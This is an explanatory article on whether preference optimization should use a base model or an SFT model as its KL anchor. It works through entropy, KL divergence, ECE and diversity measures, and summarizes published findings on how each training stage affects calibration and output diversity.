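# Base model or fine-tuned model as the KL anchor: what happens to calibration and output diversity

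## The stages of training and the two candidate anchors

A large language model is a program that takes some text and computes a probability for each token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. It writes by sampling one token at a time from those probabilities. Developers usually train an assistant in three stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces the base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses turns the base model into the SFT model. Preference optimization then raises the probability of responses that people prefer, or that a second model trained on people's judgments scores highly.

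In the last stage, developers often penalize the model for moving away from a frozen earlier model. This is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the distance between the two models. The frozen model is the anchor, which most papers call the reference policy or reference model. Either the base model or the SFT model can serve as the anchor. The choice could affect calibration and diversity, which researchers often find are stronger in base models than in finished assistants. A model is well calibrated when the probabilities it gives its answers match how often those answers are right. Diversity is how much its repeated responses to one prompt differ.

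### One prompt through three stages

A base model has learned to continue documents, so given the prompt "Name a fruit.", it may well continue with "Name a vegetable. Name a color.", as if the prompt opened a school worksheet. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) notes that GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, was trained to predict the next token of a web page, which is a different goal from following a user's instructions. When a base model does name a fruit, its choices vary roughly as fruits vary in the text it learned from.

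OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations of good responses, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with demonstrations. A model trained this way answers "Name a fruit." with a fruit. If most of the demonstrations for similar prompts happen to use apples, the training also raises the probability of "apple".

For preference optimization, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. They then used a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) to adjust the SFT model so that its responses to another set of prompts earned higher rewards. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it produced the InstructGPT models. If the people who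 rank responses tend to prefer "apple", the reward model learns that preference and the probability of "apple" rises again.

Invented numbers make the sequence concrete. Suppose that only four answers are possible:

| | Base model | SFT model | After preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| banana | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| mango | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| fig | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
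| Entropy (nats) | 1.28 | 1.06 | 0.54 |
| Effective number of answers | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

### Entropy and KL divergence

Each column of probabilities is a policy, which in reinforcement learning means a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Below, "the policy" means the model being trained.

Entropy measures how widely a policy π spreads its probability:

H(π) = −Σ π(y) ln π(y)

The sum runs over all responses y, and the natural logarithm gives the result in nats. Entropy is zero when one response has all the probability. With four answers, it peaks at ln 4, or 1.39 nats, when all four are equally likely. The exponential of the entropy is the effective number of answers, which is the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy.

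KL divergence compares two policies:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The KL divergence of the tuned policy (the last column of the table) from the SFT model is 0.85 ln(0.85/0.60) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.20) + 0.04 ln(0.04/0.15) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.05) = 0.16 nats. Its divergence from the base model is 0.44 nats. The order of the two policies matters, since the divergence of the base model from the tuned policy is 0.58 nats.

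The KL penalty is an average over the policy's own responses. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert explains that it penalizes the policy for placing probability where the anchor would not. If the policy gives any probability to an answer that has zero probability under the anchor, the divergence is infinite. Dropping an answer that the anchor can produce increases the divergence much less. For example, a policy that never outputs "fig" but otherwise keeps the base model's proportions is only 0.11 nats from the base model.

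No one can sum over every possible response of a real model. The usual shortcut, given in Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is to sample responses from the policy, compute their log-probabilities under both models and average the difference.

### The objective and three ways of training on it

With a KL penalty, training looks for the policy that maximizes

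E[r] − β·KL(policy ‖ anchor)

Here E[r] is the average reward of the policy's own responses, and the coefficient β sets how strongly distance from the anchor is penalized. Suppose "apple" earns a reward of 1, every other fruit earns 0, and β is 1. With the SFT model as the anchor, the tuned policy scores 0.85 − 0.16 = 0.69. The SFT model, which incurs no penalty, scores 0.60, so training favors the more concentrated tuned policy. With the base model as the anchor, the SFT model scores higher, at 0.52 compared with 0.41 for the tuned policy.

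The flip depends on β. At β = 0.02, the value used to train InstructGPT, the tuned policy scores about 0.85 under one anchor and 0.84 under the other, well above the SFT model in both cases. The effect of β depends on the size of the rewards, so β values from runs with different rewards are hard to compare.

RLHF with PPO optimizes this objective directly. The reward model scores each sampled response, and the training program subtracts a penalty for each token based on how far the policy's probability for that token has moved from the anchor's.

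Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), needs no separate reward model. It trains on pairs of responses, a preferred one y_w and a rejected one y_l. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, write out the loss that follows from the objective above:

−ln σ( β ln [π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β ln [π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] )

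The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the policy raises the probability of the preferred response, relative to the anchor, by more than it raises that of the rejected one. The anchor is therefore part of the loss, and changing it changes how every pair affects the policy during training.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether the final answer to a math problem matches the known solution. Some recipes keep the KL term and others drop it.

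Even when a recipe keeps the KL term, the code may not apply the penalty that the formula describes. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines the gradients, the directions in which training changes the model. PPO-style programs subtract the estimated divergence from the reward. GRPO, which scores each response against the average of a group of responses to the same question, adds the estimate to the loss instead. The simplest estimator is the plain difference of log-probabilities. When it is added to the loss and training uses fresh samples from the current policy, its average gradient is exactly zero, so on average it does not pull the policy towards the anchor at any β. GRPO's usual estimator does pull the policy towards the anchor, but its gradient differs from that of the true divergence. A reported β above zero is therefore weak evidence of how strongly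 a run tied its policy to the anchor.

### Which anchors developers use

The SFT model is the standard anchor. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the reference as most often the instruction-tuned model, and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* prescribes the SFT model whenever one is available, because the responses in preference datasets come from it. When there is no SFT model, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use that as the anchor.

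InstructGPT followed the standard choice of an SFT model as the anchor, but this was a different SFT model from the one Ouyang and colleagues report as a baseline. The baseline was trained for 16 epochs (passes over the demonstrations), while the anchor was trained for two, with 10 percent pretraining data mixed in, and presumably stayed closer to GPT-3. The final InstructGPT models were also trained with an extra objective term that rewarded assigning high probability to pretraining text. In a side experiment on their smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the team used pretrained GPT as the anchor.

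In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts. They then ran PPO with this SFT model as the anchor and β set to 0.05.

The best-known example of reinforcement learning from a base model is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The developers applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base and skipped SFT, on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would explore. The reward was rule-based and depended on correct answers and the right format. The run had a KL penalty with β at 0.001, but the developers replaced the anchor with the latest policy every 400 steps. They explain that the policy can move far from its initial reference over thousands of steps, and that they updated the reference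 to balance exploration against stability. The base model was therefore the anchor for only the first 400 of 10,400 steps, which makes the run poor evidence about the effects of keeping a base model as the anchor throughout training.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of openly documented models, describes training the family's reasoning models with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning stage has no KL penalty. The developers say they removed it because the policy can change more freely without it, and because removing it caused neither instability nor over-optimization (the exploitation of flaws in the reward). A language model judged the responses to general chat prompts, so not all the rewards were mechanical checks.

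Lambert lists GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 among other recent models trained without a KL penalty to a reference model. In TMax, a recipe for training agents that operate a computer terminal, Lambert and coworkers found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on β = 0. Such runs have no anchor to choose, but the choice still has to be made in RLHF with a reward model and in DPO, which Olmo 3 still uses before its reinforcement learning.

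### Anchor and starting point

The starting point is the model whose weights the policy has when training begins. It is a separate choice from the anchor, although developers usually make both choices together. The policies of InstructGPT and of Kirk and colleagues started from the SFT models that also served as their anchors. In DPO too, Liu and colleagues note, the reference is typically the model that training starts from. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the base model and was also anchored to it for the first 400 steps.

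Because of this habit, most comparisons between published models can't isolate the anchor's effect. Suppose a model trained by reinforcement learning from a base model gives more varied answers than one trained from an SFT model. The difference could come from the starting weights or the anchor, and often the two runs also used different rewards and prompts. The starting weights don't appear in the objective, but they can still affect the result because training stops after a limited number of steps and the policy can keep behaviors of the model it began as. A clean test would hold the starting weights, data, reward and β fixed and change only the anchor. Liu and colleagues came close to this design when they kept the SFT model as the starting point for DPO and replaced the anchor with more capable models.

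Many papers use "base model" for whatever model reinforcement learning starts from. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) defines RLHF as starting from "an initial base model" and treats pretraining as an optional earlier step, with no separate SFT stage in its outline. Shah and colleagues state that the initial base model is the reference in all their experiments, but one of the models they train is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already tuned as an assistant. A KL penalty "to the base model" may therefore use a fine-tuned model as its anchor, and readers can tell only from the training details. Here "base model" always means the model after pretraining and before any tuning as an assistant.

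### The inference from anchor to properties

The belief that fine-tuning reduces calibration and diversity is widespread. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that pretrained models often produce well-calibrated probabilities, that RLHF models may lose this calibration, and that RLHF models' output distributions have low entropy. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a manuscript published by the research group EleutherAI, calls the low diversity of instruction-tuned models a well-known anecdotal observation and gives ChatGPT's small stock of jokes as an example.

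How much an anchor could help depends on the stage at which calibration or diversity is lost. If SFT has already damaged one of these properties, a penalty towards the SFT model ties the policy to a model that lacks it, and only the base model still has it. If the damage comes entirely from preference optimization, the SFT model is as good an anchor as the base model. Kirk and colleagues found much less diversity after RLHF than after SFT, so some of the loss happens during preference optimization, but this comparison doesn't show how much diversity was already lost during SFT.

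The case for anchoring to the base model rests on two premises:

1. Base models are better calibrated and more diverse than the models that developers tune from them.
2. A KL penalty preserves in the policy what the anchor has.

The conclusion is that preference optimization anchored to the base model keeps both its calibration and its diversity.

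## Calibration: what it means and at which stage it is lost

The first premise is that base models are better calibrated than their fine-tuned versions. The evidence for this varies with how researchers measure a model's confidence and word the prompt. The stage at which calibration drops also varies, which affects how useful the SFT model is as an anchor.

### Expected calibration error

A model's confidence is the probability it attaches to the answer it gives. In a perfectly calibrated model, answers with a confidence of 0.6 are right 60 percent of the time, and the same holds for every value p:

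P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

No test has enough answers at each exact value of p to check this directly. Researchers instead sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, give the standard formula for the expected calibration error (ECE):

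ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |acc_m − conf_m|

The sum runs over the bins. N is the total number of answers, n_m is the number in bin m, conf_m is their average confidence, and acc_m is the share of them that are right.

Suppose that two models answer the same 100 two-option questions, choose the same option every time and get 70 right. Only their confidence differs:

| Answers | Share right | Confidence, model A | Gap, model A | Confidence, model B | Gap, model B |
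|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Model A has an ECE of 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02. Model B has an ECE of 0.40 × 0.18 + 0.30 × 0.19 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.16, all of it from overconfidence. Someone who accepts only answers with confidence above 0.85 would take 30 answers from model A, 3 of them wrong, and 60 from model B, 12 of them wrong.

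A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence is informative. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, point out that a system that guesses at random between two options and always reports 50 percent confidence has a perfect ECE. Researchers therefore often also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Models A and B have the same AUROC because they rank the answers in the same order, so a model can lose calibration and still separate right answers from wrong ones as well as before.

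Papers also compute ECE in different ways, so its values are safer to compare within one paper than between papers. For example, Tian and colleagues square the gaps, and others put the same number of answers in each bin.

### Three measures of confidence

For a multiple-choice question, a model's confidence is usually the probability it assigns to the answer's letter as the next token. For a short written answer, some researchers average the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

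Token probabilities are harder to interpret when one answer has many wordings. A model asked for the capital of France may split its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and a full sentence. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sample 50 responses to each question and group them by meaning, mostly with the help of a second language model. The model's confidence is the share of responses in the largest group, so if 35 of the 50 mean "Paris", its confidence is 0.7.

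A researcher can also ask the model how sure it is and take the number or phrase in its reply. This stated confidence is itself generated text, and it can differ from the other measures. A model might answer "Paris" in all 50 samples but say each time that it is 80 percent sure.

The choice of anchor should affect token probabilities and sample shares more directly than other measures, because both come straight from the distributions that the KL penalty compares.

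### Why pretraining favors calibration

Pretraining minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that after a certain kind of question, "yes" follows 70 percent of the time in the training text and "no" follows 30 percent of the time. A model that gives "yes" the probability p has an average loss of

L(p) = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

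The slope of this function, −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), is zero only at p = 0.7. The loss is 0.61 there, 0.76 at p = 0.9 and 1.39 at p = 0.99. Statisticians call a score a proper scoring rule when, as here, reporting the true frequencies gives the best expected result.

Reward, by contrast, can push the model toward certainty. Suppose the model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and "yes" is right 70 percent of the time. If the model answers "yes" with probability p, its average reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p. This rises from 0.58 at p = 0.7 to 0.70 at p = 1, so the best policy is to answer "yes" every time, though a KL penalty opposes this shift.

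The scoring-rule argument applies to single tokens. It doesn't explain why a base model's answers should be calibrated once someone groups them by meaning, since pretraining never scores meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues propose a mechanism with three steps:

1. Suppose a model is right on only 60 percent of the questions where its largest group of answers has a 70 percent share. It could lower its loss by reducing the probability of every response in that group whenever the share is 70 percent. The team proves that a model is perfectly calibrated on groups of answers exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.
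2. Pretraining should already have made any such adjustment that is easy to learn.
3. The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict the distribution of its own final answers before it writes the first token.

The team fully proves only the equivalence in step 1. For the other two steps, they prove weaker versions and rely on experiments. In one experiment, they trained a small add-on to Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's answers to grade-school math problems from the question alone. The models whose answer distributions the add-on predicted best were also the best calibrated.

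The theory implies that base models should be calibrated when they answer immediately. In more than 650 evaluations, on two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters, and size made no clear difference.

Cross-entropy rewards agreement with the training text, even where the text is false. Nakkiran and colleagues expect their result to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because a model that matches the frequencies in its training text would repeat those misconceptions.

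### How the prompt affects a base model

All of those evaluations put five worked examples in the prompt. Earlier studies show how much such prompt details affect a base model's calibration. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic's base models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on many multiple-choice tests. When the prompt listed the options with letters, the largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA. Calibration improved with size and with worked examples. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, and the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely.

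He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, explain much of the effect of worked examples. They tested Meta's Llama and Llama 2 models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, on seven tasks. The base models had a far higher ECE without examples than with five, and the gap was widest in the large models. Without examples, the base models often gave little probability to starting their response with a letter at all. He and colleagues write the probability of a response as a product:

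P(response) = P(answer | format) · P(format)

Suppose a base model puts 30 percent of its total probability on the answer letters, and 80 percent of that share on option B. Its measured confidence in B is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If B is right 80 percent of the time on such questions, the model looks badly underconfident. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raises the letters' share of the total probability from 30 percent to nearly 100, and the measured confidence rises to about 0.8.

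He and colleagues also tried ending the prompt with an opening parenthesis, which makes the model very likely to continue with a letter. This narrowed the difference between prompts with and without examples. The base models' relative probabilities for the options were therefore fairly sound, especially in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and much of the error came from uncertainty about the answer format.

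The tuned models, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat, readily answered with a letter. They had a higher average ECE than their base models at every size, and worked examples barely helped them.

### GPT-4 and the temperature repair

Later papers on this subject often cite a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The plots show GPT-4's calibration on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, before and after post-training. For every question, OpenAI recorded the model's probability for each of the four letters, sorted these probabilities into bins and plotted the share of correct options in each bin. The reported ECE is 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 for the post-trained one. Each question contributes three wrong options, many presumably with probabilities near zero, so these values aren't comparable with an ECE computed only from the chosen answers.

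The model's knowledge probably changed little, since OpenAI found that the base and RLHF versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. But OpenAI published calibration plots only for these two versions, not for an intermediate SFT model, and didn't disclose the details of the training method, such as any KL anchor. The loss of calibration could therefore have come from SFT, RLHF or both, and the comparison doesn't isolate the anchor's effect.

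A year earlier, Kadavath and colleagues had run a quick experiment on a policy that Anthropic trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its calibration looked very poor, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely repaired it on three different tests. A temperature of T raises each of the model's probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, so values above 1 flatten the distribution.

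In the two-model example above, a temperature of 2.5 turns model B's confidence values back into model A's because model B is a uniformly sharpened copy of model A. Adjusting the temperature also repaired the calibration of Anthropic's policy, which suggests that RLHF had mostly sharpened its answer probabilities and left their order intact. If that were the usual effect, developers could restore much of a policy's calibration after training by adjusting only the temperature, whichever model was the KL anchor.

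In the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat, He and colleagues found less uniform damage. For each task, they looked for the temperature that brought the chat model's answer probabilities closest to those of its base model. The best temperature was 1.25 on a set of elementary science questions, 2.27 on MMLU and 3.62 on the detection of toxic comments. Kadavath and colleagues had warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

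### Which stage does the damage

Zhu and colleagues tracked the ECE of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA through both later stages on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in Wikipedia text, and answering MMLU questions.

SFT generally raised the ECE, and more epochs raised it further. The damage was greatest with Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written tasks. It was smaller with OpenAssistant, a more varied set of conversations written by volunteers, even though the team cut the two datasets to the same size. On MMLU, the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than LLaMA after one epoch, but further training made its calibration worse. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, prevented most of the damage.

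SFT harms calibration even though it uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining. The loss is lowest when the model matches the frequencies in its training data, and a few thousand similar demonstrations have different frequencies from a large body of text. With repeated epochs, the model can also lower its loss by giving nearly all the probability to the one response it has seen for each prompt. Nakkiran and colleagues describe a similar problem in image classifiers, which developers often keep training after the loss on new data has begun to rise. By this reasoning, a lightly trained SFT model should keep more of the base model's calibration. InstructGPT's anchor, trained with two epochs of SFT, may have kept more than the 16-epoch baseline.

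When Zhu and colleagues ran PPO on the model they had tuned on Alpaca, its ECE barely changed. This is only weak evidence that RLHF doesn't harm calibration, because the model was already poorly calibrated and they used LoRA, which had limited the damage in their own SFT runs.

Two other studies tracked calibration or confidence by stage and found a different pattern in a different family of models. He et al. examined AlpacaFarm, which applies SFT and PPO to LLaMA, and Zephyr, which applies SFT and DPO to Mistral-7B. Nakkiran et al. also tested models trained with the Zephyr recipe.

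| Study | Models | Measure | After SFT | After preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, Alpaca data | Token probabilities | ECE rises | Little further change (PPO) |
| He and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, AlpacaFarm | Letter probabilities | Confidence rises | Confidence rises further (PPO) |
| He and colleagues | Mistral-7B, Zephyr | Letter probabilities | Calibration survives | Confidence rises sharply (DPO) |
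| Nakkiran and colleagues | Mistral-7B, Zephyr | Samples grouped by meaning | Better calibrated than after DPO | Significantly miscalibrated (DPO) |

The last two rows agree despite using different measures, but both concern the same recipe, so they count as one case. The LLaMA models were trained on Alpaca-style machine-generated instructions, while Zephyr's SFT used UltraChat, a set of dialogues. The difference in data or in base model could explain why SFT hurt calibration in one family but not the other, and no experiment has separated the two explanations.

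A small experiment by He and colleagues suggests that the effect on calibration depends on what the model learns from the training examples. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on an artificial task, picking the option that contains a given word, and then measured its calibration on MMLU. When the training signal concerned only the format of the response, MMLU calibration stayed close to that of the base model with worked examples. When it concerned the choice of option, the model became overconfident on MMLU, even though the task had almost nothing to do with MMLU's subjects. Overconfidence was worst after DPO on pairs with the same format but different choices. DPO on pairs with the same choice but different formats left calibration intact, so a preference loss need not damage calibration if the preferences have no bearing on which answer is right.

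### Recent pairs of base and tuned models

More recently, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a large calibration gap between base models and finished assistants. In *The Alignment Paradox*, they compared five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Mistral, Qwen and LLaMA families on 22,267 factual questions. They measured confidence in each answer as a form of average of its token probabilities. The base models had ECEs of 0.017 to 0.097, and the tuned models 0.262 to 0.400. Each base model gave 38 to 104 wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, while each tuned model gave 560 to 2,061. The tuned models were also 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate, which explains part of the rise in ECE.

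Huang and colleagues also followed one LLaMA-3.1-8B lineage through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They report that SFT reduced the entropy of the first answer token and that preference optimization then widened the lead of the top answer, even when it was wrong, so both stages contributed to the loss of calibration in this lineage.

Part of the gap comes from the chat template, the markup that developers wrap around a user's message. When Huang and colleagues removed it and gave three tuned models the same bare prompts as their base models, the number of highly confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral-7B, from 637 to 108 for LLaMA-3-8B and from 924 to 378 for Qwen3-8B. The base models made 63, 18 and 92 such errors. By these counts, the template accounts for about half of the increase over the base model in Mistral and well over half in the other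 two, although Huang and colleagues conclude that the changed weights account for most of it. The counts are rough, since the base Qwen3-8B makes 50 such errors in one of the paper's tables and 92 in another. Still, the template can't explain the whole gap, because the tuned models made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base models on identical prompts.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a related effect of the conversational format. Instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own output than when the user supplies the same answer.

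Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base and chat models on two sets of factual questions. They sampled 12 answers to each question and used the spread of the answers to predict which were right. They call the result calibration, but they measured AUROC, on which a higher score is better:

| | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, one wording | 87.5 | 79.2 |
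| TriviaQA, six paraphrases | 88.1 | 83.6 |
| Natural Questions, one wording | 77.8 | 68.1 |
| Natural Questions, six paraphrases | 77.9 | 73.1 |

Spreading the 12 samples over six paraphrases of the question made almost no difference for the base model and closed roughly half the gap for the chat model. The chat model's answers depended more on the exact wording, so repeated samples from one wording understated its uncertainty.

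Tuning could have produced these results just by sharpening the distribution. Uniform sharpening leaves the order of confidence values unchanged, but a sharpened model often gives the same answer 12 times out of 12. Many questions then tie at zero spread, and ties lower the AUROC even if the underlying probabilities still rank the answers correctly.

### Confidence stated in words

The probabilities that tuned models write out can often be better calibrated than the frequencies of their sampled answers. Tian and colleagues tested this on ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), GPT-4, two versions of Claude and the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat. Token probabilities weren't available for several of these models, so the team sampled ten answers per question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the most common answer. They compared this share with the probability that the model wrote out when prompted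 for its best guess.

On TriviaQA, GPT-4's ECE was 0.078 when its confidence was estimated from samples and 0.024 when it stated its confidence. ChatGPT's ECE was 0.140 from samples and 0.068 from stated confidence. On science questions, asking for a single guess and its probability lowered ChatGPT's ECE only slightly, from 0.256 to 0.234, but asking for four guesses with a probability for each lowered it to 0.065. Reasoning step by step before stating a probability didn't help.

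An exception was Claude 1, whose stated confidence on the science questions was worse calibrated than the confidence estimated from its samples (ECE 0.265 against 0.216). The gains for Llama-2-Chat were also less consistent than those for the GPT models. All the models were poorly calibrated on TruthfulQA, where even GPT-4's stated confidence in a single guess had an ECE of 0.350.

Tian and colleagues also found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama-70B's token probabilities. They didn't ask base models to state their confidence, so their results can't show whether tuning improves or harms a model's ability to do this accurately. They do show that an assistant with overconfident samples can still give useful estimates of its own uncertainty. A developer who needs only a stated probability has less reason to care whether the KL penalty preserves the base model's distribution.

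### Reasoning models

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer. The mechanism proposed by Nakkiran and colleagues implies that this should break calibration even in a base model, because a model can't predict the distribution of its final answers before it works through the problem. In their math experiments, base models that reasoned step by step were indeed underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer across 50 samples was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of them. When the same base models answered immediately, they were well calibrated, though less accurate.

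Instruction-tuned models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on the grade-school problems and overconfident on harder, competition-style ones. The base models were not well calibrated either, so anchoring to one would preserve little calibration for this use.

Most 2026 studies that compare training methods on such tasks find that reinforcement learning leaves models more overconfident than SFT does. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that every model tested had an ECE above 0.3 on math benchmarks before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and that overconfidence increased afterwards. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) finds that GRPO raises accuracy more than SFT but leaves the model overconfident, while SFT gives much better calibration, even on data unlike the training data. The paper suggests that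 this happens because almost every reasoning path the model samples already ends in a high-probability decision, so there are almost no cautious paths for the reward to reinforce.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SFT, GRPO and DPO on identical data. SFT reached an average ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879, compared with AUROCs of 0.809 for GRPO and 0.785 for DPO. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so SFT repaired calibration that an earlier stage had damaged. However, the training data covered the same seven benchmarks as the test, which is the setting where cross-entropy should work best, and ordinary SFT on general demonstrations lacks that advantage.

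SFT on reasoning traces can also make a model's confidence less informative. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a version fine-tuned on long chains of thought from a stronger model, keeping only those that ended in a correct answer. It measures how well each model's confidence before reasoning predicts the difficulty of a problem. The average AUROC over four math benchmarks fell from 0.594 to 0.526, close to chance, after fine-tuning. A dataset without failures gives a model no examples of problems it should doubt, which may explain the drop.

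The experiments with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct started from models that had already been post-trained. They provide evidence about how SFT and reinforcement learning affect calibration, but they can't show how much of a base model's calibration either method removes.

### The form of the premise that stands

The evidence supports the first premise for short, direct answers. When the prompt contains worked examples or lists the options, a base model is usually better calibrated than the assistant tuned from it, whether confidence is measured by letter probabilities or sample shares. The result for letter probabilities is most reliable in large models. No one has compared base and tuned models on stated confidence, so the premise lacks support there. It fails for step-by-step math, where base models are also miscalibrated.

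The condition about the prompt matters for the choice of anchor because a KL penalty compares the policy with the anchor on the training prompts, which are usually plain user requests without worked examples. On such prompts, a base model assigns much of its probability to text that doesn't answer the question. The parenthesis experiment of He and colleagues suggests that the base model's relative probabilities for the possible answers may still be sound, but they tested this only on multiple-choice questions.

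The SFT model's value as an anchor depends on how it was fine-tuned. After SFT like Zephyr's, it is still well calibrated, so the base model has little advantage in this respect. After several epochs on data like Alpaca, the SFT model has lost much of its calibration, and only the base model could pass good calibration on to the policy.

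## Output diversity: what it means and at which stage it shrinks

Calibration matters for questions with a right answer, but for a request such as "write me a story", users may care more about how much the responses vary. The first premise is that responses from base models vary more than those from the assistants tuned from them. The evidence for this, and for the training stage at which variety shrinks, depends on what researchers count as variety.

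### Token entropy and the variety of whole responses

Token entropy is the entropy of a model's distribution over the next token. It is easy to compute, and researchers often average it over all positions in a response, but it can miss a lack of variety that any reader would notice.

The reason is that the entropy of a whole story splits into two parts:

H(story) = H(ending) + H(story | ending)

Suppose a model writes stories of 500 tokens with an average token entropy of 2 nats, and every story ends with a wedding. The whole story has an entropy of 1,000 nats, all of it from the wording, because the ending never varies. Another model varies its wording just as much but also chooses among four equally likely endings. Its stories have an entropy of 1,001.39 nats, or 2.003 per token, a difference too small to see on a chart of token entropy.

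Low token entropy can also be misleading. When asked whether a tax is fair, a model might give "Yes" and "No" similar probabilities as the first word, then put nearly all the probability on one option for each later word. Its average token entropy would be close to zero, even though repeated sampling would produce essays arguing opposite sides.

*Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes the diversity of token predictions from the diversity of generated outputs and reports that SFT and reward-based tuning affect the two differently.

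### Measures on sets of responses

To measure the variety of whole responses, researchers sample many of them and compute a score D for the set. Kirk and colleagues apply such scores in two ways. Per-input diversity is the score for repeated responses to one prompt, averaged over N prompts:

per-input diversity = (1/N) Σ D(responses to prompt i)

Across-input diversity is measured on a set containing one response to each prompt. A model that always tells one joke when asked about cats and a different one when asked about dogs has no per-input diversity but some across-input diversity. Per-input diversity is closer to what a KL penalty affects, since the penalty compares two models' responses to the same prompt.

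The score itself can be lexical, semantic or logical. Lexical scores count different words and phrases. A common one, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), divides the number of distinct word sequences, U, by the number that random draws would produce:

EAD = U / (V · [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T])

T is the total number of sequences in the responses and V is the vocabulary size. "The dog ran home" and "the dog ran off" contain eight words, five of them distinct. With a vocabulary of 50,000, eight random draws would almost always give eight distinct words, so the score for single words is about 5/8, or 0.63. The adjustment matters for long texts, where some repetition is inevitable.

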